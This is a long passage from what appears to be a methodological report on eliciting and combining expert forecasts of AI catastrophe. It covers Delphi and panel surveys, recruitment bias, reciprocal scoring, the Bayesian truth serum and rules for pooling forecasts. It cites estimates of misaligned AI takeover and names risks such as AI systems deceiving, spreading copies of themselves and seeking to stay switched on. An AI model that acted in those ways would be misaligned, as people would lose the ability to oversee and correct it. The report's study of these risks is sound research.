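In open debate, people defer to whoever is famous or sure of themselves. The Delphi method avoids this by sharing the experts' reasons anonymously. Its repeated rounds also clear up accidental disagreements, because someone who has misread a definition will usually notice when the other answers make no sense to them. Saeri and colleagues ran three Delphi rounds with their 272 experts in late 2025 and published the results in June 2026.

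For each of 24 risks, the experts divided probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to late 2030. They did this under two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue what they already do and add no safeguards aimed at AI. In the other, they adopt "pragmatic mitigations".

Under business as usual, the highest-rated risk was that AI systems would acquire dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to deceive, design weapons or spread copies of themselves. On average, experts gave this a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. They gave reckless competition between developers or states a 16.6% chance. With mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, but the number above 10% fell from 18 to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power,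 inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

These figures can't be combined into a total without knowing how much the categories overlap, and they overlap a great deal. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between developers could cause either. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance, there would be a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, even with the mitigations, but the overlap means they aren't independent.

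These estimates are also hard to compare with the XPT's because they are means, which a minority of very high answers can pull up, whereas the XPT reported medians. The study's catastrophic level included harms that can't be counted, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy, alongside fairly low thresholds for deaths and losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to these definitions could move a risk above or below 10%. The study is much better evidence of which risks experts consider worst than of how likely a catastrophe is.

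### A standing panel

LEAP surveys the same people every month, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to continue it into 2028. Each wave has a theme, and panellists give reasons for their forecasts. The organisers also use open questions to prepare later ones. In one wave, for example, they asked panellists to list things AI could not do, then turned the most common answers into forecasting questions for the next wave.

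When the institute first published results, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, mostly people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies. It weighted the public's answers to match the US population.

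Economists and industry staff made much the same forecasts of AI progress in the first three waves. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups and found a statistically significant difference in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where the two differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress.

LEAP's median forecasts of an AI catastrophe were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Using the same definition, the XPT's AI experts had given 5% by 2050. The forecasts probably differ because the institute asked different people, since it would be odd for experts to have become calmer over four years in which AI advanced enormously. LEAP looked for leading figures in several professions, most of whom don't study extinction for a living. The XPT recruited experts who were willing to spend months on the subject,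 and 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

A standing panel can avoid this confusion. If its median forecast changes, the organisers can compare the answers of people who responded both times to see whether they changed their minds or the panel's membership changed. This only works if the organisers keep track of who leaves.

### How much recruitment changes the answer

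Samotsvety published an unusually clear test of this in 2022. Eleven of its forecasters gave an aggregate probability of 25% for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe prevented advanced AI first. Eli Lifland, a co-founder who collected the forecasts, then calculated a separate figure of 14% for the five who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined. Ignoring some trimming of extreme answers, this implies roughly 38% for the other six.

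The five gave an 86% chance that AI would transform the economy by 2100, slightly above the whole group's 81%, but they differed from the other group on whether this would end badly. All of them had strong forecasting records, and most had read or skimmed the same long report on the danger of AI systems that seek power, so differences in skill or information don't obviously explain the disagreement. With five people in one group and six in the other, though, one or two unusual individuals could produce much of the difference. Individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

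*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competition between developers, still uses the 25% estimate from 11 people as the cautious alternative to a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. In that model, a common rule for all developers cuts the risk by 69 percentage points if the starting figure is 75%, and by 21 points if it is 25%. If Lifland had published only the 14%, the cautious case would presumably be lower.

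A group chosen for its concern about AI will report more of it. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety asked attendees for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause, before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the range was 5% to 95%. A critic objected that the guest list favoured people with a shared outlook, and an organiser accepted that this was fair for an event about existential risk. The survey usefully records what leaders in this field believe, but it can't show what informed people in general would believe, because hardly anyone who thought the risk negligible would make a career of reducing it.

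Selection also works in the opposite direction, since experts may be calm because they have never looked into the matter. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The paper's table implies a higher figure: 63% had never heard of the idea or had only heard of it, which leaves 37% who knew at least a little. By either count, most respondents did not know a basic argument for the danger, and those least familiar with such concepts were the least concerned.

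Learning about the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about them. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in AI safety. These ten or so people would score high on both familiarity and concern, which could create some of the correlation on its own. The finding is still a good reason for organisers to test what panellists know before the first forecast, and to report results separately for those who know the main arguments on both sides.

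Surveys of what researchers want depend just as much on the sample. Tech Brew (2025) covered one in which about four in ten AI researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% supported it. In November 2026 Sandle reported a majority for slowing or stopping, which could reflect a big change of opinion or just a different mix of respondents. In Field's survey, most safety researchers wanted human-level AI "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided, so the share of each group in the sample affects the total. A large sample does not remove this doubt. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* accused even the largest of the AI Impacts surveys of leaning towards alarm.

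No recruitment method will be neutral, but a team can at least write down its rule for inviting people before it sees any forecasts, publish how many declined or dropped out, and ask everyone about their job and their earlier involvement in the debate. Readers learn more from Samotsvety's split than from the headline figure, and the split took one extra calculation.

### Why informed groups disagree

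The XPT's experts and superforecasters disagreed on questions without precedent. On questions with plenty of past data, such as climate change or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, they gave similar and sensible answers, as Astral Codex Ten pointed out. Lack of effort or intelligence therefore does not explain the gaps between them.

Superforecasters and AI experts also largely agreed about near-term AI progress, and their forecasts for three standard AI tests in 2030 were almost the same. Different expectations about whether very powerful AI will arrive this century explain part of their disagreement about extinction risk, though how large a part depends on what "powerful" means. In a survey after the tournament, Hadshar reports, superforecasters gave a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, which rose to 1% when they assumed that by 2070 AI could replace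 human labour cheaply across the economy. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, so the assumption narrowed the gap from ninefold to sixfold. The gap was only threefold when the survey instead asked them to assume a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15%.

The remaining arguments concern what happens once such systems exist. XPT teams with low forecasts stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, since millions of people live in very remote places, an AI system would gain little by hunting them down, and humans would defend themselves. Teams with higher forecasts listed many possible routes, including engineered viruses, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that only one attempt has to work. The teams also disagreed about whether people would be cautious about giving AI control of critical systems or would hand it over for the sake of efficiency.

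These arguments rest on different starting points. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the history of species, in which the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, wiped out large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also placed more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. Both starting points are reasonable, and neither comes from knowledge of machine learning. In the XPT, participants who gave high forecasts for AI disasters also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear disasters, which is further evidence that general outlook matters.

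One of the most informative cruxes for both sides was whether others in their own group would change their minds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is mostly sensible, since a change of mind among people one trusts suggests that something surprising has happened. But it also means that the opinions of 11 people who all know each other are not fully independent.

### Whether to give experts more weight

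One reason to choose superforecasters is that they have a scored record, which most experts lack. They also have less of a personal stake in the answer. Someone who has spent ten years on AI risk probably entered the field because the danger seemed large, and would find it hard to conclude that it was small. An outsider can more easily say that the people in a field have persuaded one another of something false.

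But that record comes from questions that resolved within about two years, while the XPT's questions covered the next eight decades. Many superforecasters were also new to the subject. McCluskey met several who saw the AI progress of 2022 as another round of hype, and couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why this time might be different. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by 2024 was $35 million, but a leak soon suggested that GPT-4 had already cost $63 million.

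In the Samotsvety post, Lifland ranks people who have good judgement and have spent a great deal of time on AI risk first, then Samotsvety itself, then superforecasters in general. Experts with good judgement who haven't thought much about the risk rank roughly level with Samotsvety and superforecasters. Lifland gives little weight to large surveys of AI researchers, because most researchers don't see such forecasting as their job. Lifland admits to being biased about where Samotsvety ranks. The post's evidence includes a forecast from a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, when superforecasters gave an 84% chance of no invasion and Lifland gave 55%. As a commenter noted, it is easy to find cases where any group went wrong, and a fair test would choose the questions in advance.

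The case for using experts depends on what they are expert in. McCluskey noticed nobody in the XPT with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organisers seem to have chosen experts for respectable publications about catastrophic risks rather than for knowledge of machine learning. Nobody is an expert on the whole question, since someone who knows how to train a model may know nothing about epidemics, armies or how governments behave in a crisis, all of which affect whether a dangerous system kills a billion people.

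No study has shown which group is more accurate about events this distant, so any fixed weighting would be a guess. A team should recruit both groups and publish their medians separately, as the XPT did. It should also look for people with a good forecasting record who have studied AI risk for hundreds of hours, since this combination seems more promising than either qualification alone. These people are rare, and they can still disagree a lot, as Samotsvety's two figures show. If someone insists on a single number, the team can show how it changes with the weight given to each group. For extinction in the XPT, it ranges from 0.38% to 3%.

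The table lists the main estimates, with the event that each one covers.

| Study | Group | Event | Horizon | Median, unless noted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2.13% |
| XPT, 2022 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 12% |
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
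| Samotsvety, 2022 | All 11 forecasters | Misaligned AI takeover | 2100 | 25% (aggregate) |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Five not previously engaged in effective altruism | Misaligned AI takeover | 2100 | 14% (aggregate) |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Sceptics | Extinction or permanent collapse from AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Concerned experts | Extinction or permanent collapse from AI | 2100 | 20% |
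| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Sceptics | Extinction, halved population or very low well-being from AI | 1,000 years | 30% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Concerned experts | Extinction, halved population or very low well-being from AI | 1,000 years | 40% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | AI experts | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities, business as usual | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
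| Summit survey, 2026 | AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Experts | AI kills over 10% of people | 2030 | 0.3% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Experts | AI kills over 10% of people | 2050 | 2% |

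## Rewarding honest answers when the outcome cannot be checked in time

The Brier and logarithmic scores encourage honesty only if someone checks the outcome and pays forecasters accordingly. For a forecast of catastrophe by 2100, that payment is more than seventy years away. To a forecaster who discounts future money at 5% a year, a $100 prize paid in 2100 is worth less than $3 today. Forecasters also get no feedback in the meantime, so they can't learn from their mistakes.

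Extinction adds a worse problem because nobody would be left to collect a penalty. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is q, reports p, and will owe a penalty equal to the Brier score. The expected penalty is normally q(1−p)² + (1−q)p². The first term applies only if extinction happens, so the forecaster expects to pay only (1−q)p². Forecasters can minimize this by answering 0%, whatever they believe.

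Two people can partly avoid this problem with a bet in which the sceptic pays now and the worried person repays a larger sum later if the world survives. Over decades, though, the terms would depend as much on interest rates and trust as on how likely each person thinks extinction is. Most research has instead looked for ways to reward forecasters for something organisers can check within weeks, such as how well they predict other people's answers.

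### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed splitting forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer their forecast comes to the other team's median. Forecasters who expect the other team to look for the truth should therefore earn the most by giving their own best guess at the truth.

Rewarding forecasters for matching answers doesn't automatically produce honest ones. The paper describes three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Agreement on any of these answers is stable. If two people say 0, for example, the third loses the prize by saying anything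 else.

To rule out the lazy answers, the paper assumes that Anna always does the work and that Bob and Charlie know that someone will. It also assumes that everyone who does the work expects other careful people to reach the same answer. This second assumption is doubtful for AI catastrophe. The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts spent months on the same extinction question, and the two groups' final forecasts still differed by a factor of eight. A worried expert who expects careful sceptics on the other team to say 0.4% would earn more by reporting something close to 0.4%.

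Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including the oil price and COVID-19 cases in India. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, each with different rules for winning a $100 prize.

| What won the prize | People | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the real outcome | 423 | −0.53 |
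| Closeness to a panel of superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| A random draw | 433 | −0.34 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations from the random-draw group's average. Scoring people on how well they predicted the superforecasters worked about as well as scoring them against reality, and both worked better than offering no incentive. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, the group scored against reality did slightly better.

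But the 17 superforecasters on that panel were competing for a prize for accuracy against the real outcomes, so participants were predicting people who had good reason to get the answer right. Neither team has that reason when forecasting extinction by 2100, and the experiment did not test whether two teams without it would stay close to the truth.

A second study came closer to those conditions. In August 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19, with and without various policies. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was too low, at 280,000 compared with an actual number of almost 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their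 true belief.

According to Hadshar, the XPT asked participants for their own forecasts for years after 2030 and, separately, for predictions of what the superforecasters and experts would say. The reciprocal score depended on the predictions, which removed participants' temptation to move their own forecasts towards the crowd. But the score gave no direct reward for a careful forecast of extinction, so participants could work hard on predicting others' answers and put little thought into their own.

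### The problem of conformity

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for agreeing with each other. This pressure can be strong. Suppose everyone has read a briefing that suggests a 1% risk, and one forecaster's own research suggests 9%. If the two sources are equally reliable, that forecaster's honest estimate is about 5%.

The forecaster now has to guess the other team's median. Its members have read the same briefing and done their own research. The forecaster's best estimate of the truth is 5%, so the forecaster expects their research to point to 5% on average. If they answer honestly, their median will be about 3%, halfway between 1% and 5%, so the forecaster should report 3%. But if the other team's members make the same adjustment, their median will be about 2%, and the forecaster should report 2%. If everyone keeps reasoning this way, they all end up reporting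 1%, and nobody's own research affects the result.

People who also care about the truth will still put some weight on their own research. Karger and colleagues' mathematical model includes this motive, and forecasters in it report their beliefs honestly, but they have only private information. If they also share one equally reliable source, such as the briefing, the weight they put on their own research becomes t/(2t + m), where t measures how much they care about the truth and m is the size of the prize. An honest forecaster would give it a weight of 1/2. With t = m the weight is 1/3, and with m = 8t it is only 1/10. A bigger prize may therefore lead people to do more research but reveal less of what they find.

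The paper's remedy is large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the whole team has only about a 0.5% chance of missing it. This should work well for facts, but it helps less when everyone has heard an argument and most reject it, as in much of the dispute over AI risk.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, a method that can reward a minority opinion. People choose an answer and predict what share of respondents will choose each one. They score well if their answer is more common than the group predicted, which Prelec called "surprisingly common".

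The score of a person who chose answer k is

score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ₖ is the share of people who chose k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is the person's own prediction of the share who chose each answer j. The first term rewards choosing an answer that is more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions of the shares. The organisers choose a positive number α as the weight of the second term.

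Suppose 100 panellists say whether the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is above 5%. Forty say yes, and each of them predicts that 35% of the panel will say yes. The other 60 say no, and each of them predicts that 20% will say yes.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share (geometric mean) | First term | Total score with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 40% | 25% | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 5% or below | 60% | 74% | −0.20 | −0.31 |

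The minority scores higher, because more people agreed with them than the panel had predicted.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as some evidence about what others think. Someone who answers yes predicts more yeses than someone who answers no, and so expects yes to be more common than the panel as a whole predicts. Prelec proved that, in a large enough group, honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that people start from the same background beliefs and differ only in what each has learned. Karger and colleagues cite a later study that found the method made answers to online surveys more honest.

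A surprisingly common answer can still be wrong. The method could also become less effective on a subject that researchers survey often. If panellists know how their colleagues answered last year, their predictions will be close to the actual shares, and the first term will be near zero for every answer. Participants also have to trust the organisers that honest answers will improve their scores, because few of them will check the proof.

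Prediction markets have a similar difficulty. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares a market that pays out at its own final price to a bubble, since nothing ties the price to the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues designed an alternative, which *Evidence Markets* (2026) summarises. People report their forecasts one after another, and after each report there is a fixed chance that the market closes. When it closes, the operator pays the earlier participants according to how well they predicted the last report. In theory honest reporting is an equilibrium, but as in reciprocal scoring, people earn money by predicting another person's forecast.

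### Short-run proxy questions

Organisers can also pay for accuracy on questions that will resolve soon and seem related to the catastrophe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend clusters of such questions, each closely related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to the others, so that every question adds new information. They suggest using both scores against real outcomes, which they call the "gold standard", and scores for predicting other people's forecasts, which they call "silver".

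Proxy questions reward people for following the field closely and updating quickly, but the forecast for 2100 has no effect on the payment. A person who predicts AI test results well can earn the full prize whatever number they give for extinction. Proxies help with the long-run question only if people who do well on them also have better judgement about catastrophe.

The XPT has provided a first test of this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and that the correlations between accuracy on these questions and forecasts of long-term risks were all close to zero. A team that gave more weight to the most accurate people would therefore have had no clear reason to raise or lower its estimate.

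Over a few quiet years, proxy questions can also reward forecasters for expecting little change, which is poor preparation for judging an unprecedented disaster. Individual XPT forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The proxies should include some quantities that are changing fast.

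### What the best predictors of others believed

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that XPT participants who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. For AI, Hadshar compares the median for the fifth of each group with the highest reciprocal scores to the median for the whole group.

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
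|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts (about 30) | 12% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

People with high reciprocal scores may have better judgement. To predict what others will say, a forecaster has to understand arguments they don't share, which should help with their own forecasts too. Hadshar notes some evidence that these people are also more accurate on short-run questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. This group also made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which the paper attributes partly to people looking for confirming evidence when they are in less danger of being proved wrong.

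Alternatively, superforecasters may have scored higher because they knew the crowd better. They were about as good as experts at predicting experts' answers, and scored higher overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Members of their small community have discussed forecasts with each other for years. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so in a crowd that is mostly calm about AI, a calm person will score well without any special insight.

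The second reading, knowledge of the crowd, seems more likely to explain most of the pattern. If better judgement led to lower estimates, people who were more accurate on the resolved questions should also tend to give lower estimates, and so far they don't. The top group of AI experts also contains only five people. A good test would be to repeat the exercise in a group where most people are worried, such as the AI safety leaders whose median was 25%. If the best predictors there gave higher estimates than their colleagues on a different panel of equally skilled forecasters, knowledge of the crowd would be the better explanation.

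### How LEAP reported votes as probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to predict what share of the panel would pick each of three scenarios for the speed of AI progress as "best matching" reality in 2030. In November 2025, the institute announced the predicted vote shares as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. It asked about votes because it can count them in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid.

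In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that the announcement left out the words "best matching". Panellists have to choose one of the three scenarios even if none fits well. One of the report's authors accepted this and promised to add the qualification.

Bouchard then noticed the larger problem, that a share of votes is not a probability. The report's author had cited research on reciprocal scoring, which uses other people's judgements in place of the outcome, to justify presenting the answers as probabilities. But even if the panel's verdict is a good substitute for the truth, the expected share of votes for "rapid" equals the probability of rapid progress only if the whole panel will agree and be right.

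The blogger titotal worked through the consequences. In a simplified version of titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. LEAP scores the answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average expected share:

0.23 × 0.85 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.35

The forecaster should answer 35% despite believing the chance is 23%. Under the same assumptions, someone who answered 23% would believe the chance of rapid progress was under 5%.

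Nobody can correct the published figure this way, because nobody knows what each respondent assumed about the panel or which question they thought they were answering. One superforecaster later admitted misreading the question. Many others probably misread it too, since the institute itself had confused the vote share with a probability.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and its public announcement. The mistake affected only one of the report's 18 questions, as titotal acknowledged, but that question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole.

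Ezra Karger still defended asking forecasters what the panel will say. A stubborn person who will call progress rapid whatever happens can honestly forecast what colleagues will say. That is a good reason to include the question, but the answer combines a view about AI with a view about the colleagues. titotal suggested also asking directly for the probability of each scenario, even though no one can score the answers. A team could help separate the two views by also asking how the panel would vote if progress really were rapid.

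Anyone who publishes a forecast of opinion should label it with whose opinion it predicts and for what date. If the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" in 2030, it is inaccurate to write that "experts give rapid progress a 23% chance." A forecast of extinction needs the same label if the forecaster's pay depended on matching another team's median.

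## Combining many forecasts into one number

Suppose five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 50%. Real panels disagree by more than this. Organisers who want one number could get anything from 0.1% to 12.8%, depending on the rule they use to combine the forecasts.

These are the common rules for combining n forecasts, p₁ to pₙ:

- The *arithmetic mean*, or simply the mean, is (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n.
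- The *median* is the middle forecast when all are in order, or the average of the middle two if n is even.
- A *trimmed mean* drops the k lowest and k highest forecasts and averages the remaining n − 2k.
- The *geometric mean of odds* converts each forecast to odds, oᵢ = pᵢ/(1−pᵢ), multiplies them and takes the nth root: O = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n). The aggregate probability is O/(1+O). Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer.
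- *Extremising* raises the pooled odds to a power d above 1 before converting them back, which gives O^d/(1+O^d). This moves the aggregate further from 50%.

In the example, the odds are roughly 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0309, 0.1111 and 1. Their product is 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, and its fifth root is 0.032, which is a probability of 3.1%. Squaring the pooled odds (d = 2) gives about 0.001, or a probability of 0.1%.

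| Rule | The five forecasts | Lowest changed to 0.0001% | Highest changed to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.8% | 12.8% | 21.8% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Trimmed mean (one dropped from each end) | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.1% | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| The same, extremised with d = 2 | 0.10% | 0.007% | 0.34% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest forecasts. One person's forecast of 50% contributes 10 of the mean's 12.8 percentage points. The geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so it falls by three-quarters if the lowest forecast drops from one in a thousand to one in a million.

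A forecast of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other forecasts, so analysts have to replace it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Utilities for Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts* (2024), a software package, substitutes the 5th percentile of the non-zero forecasts. This works well enough with hundreds of forecasters but can badly distort the aggregate with five. If the lowest forecaster in the example had answered 0%, the substitute would be about 1.3% and the aggregate 5.1%, higher than if the same person had answered 0.1%.

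### Theoretical arguments

*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the simplest argument for the mean. Suppose one of the five forecasters is right, the other four add nothing useful, and nobody can tell who is right. Each then has a one-in-five chance of being the right one, so the probability of catastrophe is the mean of their forecasts.

The arithmetic mean also keeps the probabilities adding up to 100%. In an example from the same essay, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Scaling the three numbers up to total 100% would make the probability of the first event depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two. This matters for a panel that splits catastrophe into causes, such as misuse and loss of control.

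The main argument for the geometric mean is that an extreme forecast often reflects more knowledge. A commenter on the essay simulated experts who watch the same stream of evidence but stop at random times. Those who stop later know more and tend to make more extreme forecasts. In this simulation, averaging the log odds beat averaging the probabilities. The commenter admitted that a suitable toy model can make any rule look good.

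The geometric mean of odds also gives the same answer whether the team updates on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose all five forecasters learn something that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, so everyone's odds quadruple. The geometric mean of their odds quadruples too, and the aggregate rises from 3.1% to 11.4% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first gives 37%, while updating first gives 25%.

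This is less of a defect in the mean than it seems, because the person who said 50% expected such evidence more than the person who said 0.1%, and so deserves more weight after it arrives. If the team reweights the forecasters by how likely each thought the evidence was, the mean is 37% in both cases.

How to pool forecasts also depends partly on the scoring rule. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 50%. Compared with picking one of the two at random, reporting their mean, 30%, improves the expected Brier score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, and no other forecast guarantees as much. Under the logarithmic score, the geometric mean of odds, which gives 25%, guarantees the largest improvement. So a team that cares about the difference between 0.01% and 1%, which the logarithmic score is sensitive to, has some reason to pool by odds.

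The median has less theory behind it, but it has two practical advantages. No single person can move it far unless the forecasts near the middle are widely spaced. It also doesn't depend on the time unit. The mean of the five forecasts is 12.8%, but if the team converted them into constant yearly risks over 78 years, took the mean and converted back, it would get 15.4%, while the median would still be 3%.

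### Results on questions that have resolved

In 2014 the statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median, and an extremised version did best. A larger test uses 847 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, scored so that lower is better.

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights | Log, more weight on recent forecasts |
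|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.370 |
| The same, extremised with d = 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 | 0.386 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.392 |

The ranking of the three simple rules agrees with the 2014 result, but the differences are small. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every rule by more than switching from the mean to the geometric mean did.

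Forecasters' probabilities in both data sets were too close to 50%, at least in the earlier years, so any rule that produces more extreme aggregates had an advantage. This could explain much of the geometric mean's lead, though perhaps not all of it. In another test on Metaculus data, which used the best extremising power for each rule, the geometric mean still did slightly better than the mean on the logarithmic score and equally well on the Brier score.

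These results are not good evidence about how to combine forecasts of catastrophe. When all forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the mean and the geometric mean usually differ by less than three percentage points. The Metaculus test used forecasts from 1% to 99%, so it did not cover probabilities as low as the 0.1% in the example or one in a million.

The evidence for combining forecasts at all is much stronger. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on the XPT questions that have resolved, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median was also more accurate than predicting no change, but it was not more accurate than extending past trends.

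### Why extremising is risky for rare events

Extremising accounts for the possibility that each forecaster holds a different piece of the evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a simple case. Two experts start at 50%, and each finds independent evidence that brings them down to 25%. Each piece of evidence is three to one against the event, so together they are nine to one against, and someone who knew both would say 10%. Averaging the two forecasts gives 25%, while squaring the pooled odds of 1/3 gives odds of 1/9, which is the correct 10%.

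Now suppose instead that the experts started at 10% and their evidence raised their forecasts to 25%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would then say 50%. The two forecasts are the same as before, but the right aggregate moves in the opposite direction.

A more general formula for the extremised odds is O^d/B^(d−1), where B is the odds that everyone would have given before looking at their own evidence. The usual version, O^d, sets B to 1, a starting probability of 50%. That may be reasonable for questions such as who will win an election, but hardly anyone would start at 50% for the death of a tenth of humanity.

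In the five-person example, squaring the odds relative to a starting point of 50% lowers the aggregate from 3.1% to 0.1%, while squaring them relative to a starting point of 1% raises it to 9.3%. These results differ by a factor of about 90, and no data can show which starting point is right.

The choice of d is just as uncertain. A power of 2.5, a rule of thumb from research on geopolitical questions, worsened the logarithmic score on Metaculus, as the table shows. A power of 1.5 did better there on recent questions. But by Metaculus' own measure, its users' underconfidence fell from 22% before 2020 to 4% afterwards, so a power tuned on old questions would have been too strong for new ones. A wrong power does little harm to a forecast of 40%, but a power of 2 would turn the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction into about 1 in 69,000.

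The Forecasting Research Institute's package includes a formula by the computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden that calculates d from the number of forecasters alone:

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2)/(n² − n − 1)

The formula gives a d of 1.53 for five people and approaches √3, or about 1.73, for large panels. In the example it would lower the aggregate to 0.5%. Using the formula avoids the temptation to tune d until the answer looks right, but the package's version still pushes the aggregate away from 50%. The package also has a rule that pulls the aggregate toward 50%. When the mean is below 50%, this rule drops the lowest forecasts and averages the rest. The documentation recommends it for crowds with some overconfident members. Dropping the 0.1% forecast in the example would raise the mean to 16%.

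Panels on AI risk also share much of their evidence. XPT participants spent months reading the same briefings and each other's reasons, so their forecasts drew on fewer independent pieces of evidence. A team forecasting a catastrophe should not extremise unless it can defend both its starting point and the claim that its members have different evidence.

### Weighting by performance on test questions

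All these rules can give some forecasters more weight than others. The best-developed method for setting the weights is the *classical model* of Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis. Experts first answer test questions from their own field. The organisers already know the answers or will soon learn them. For each quantity, the experts give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.

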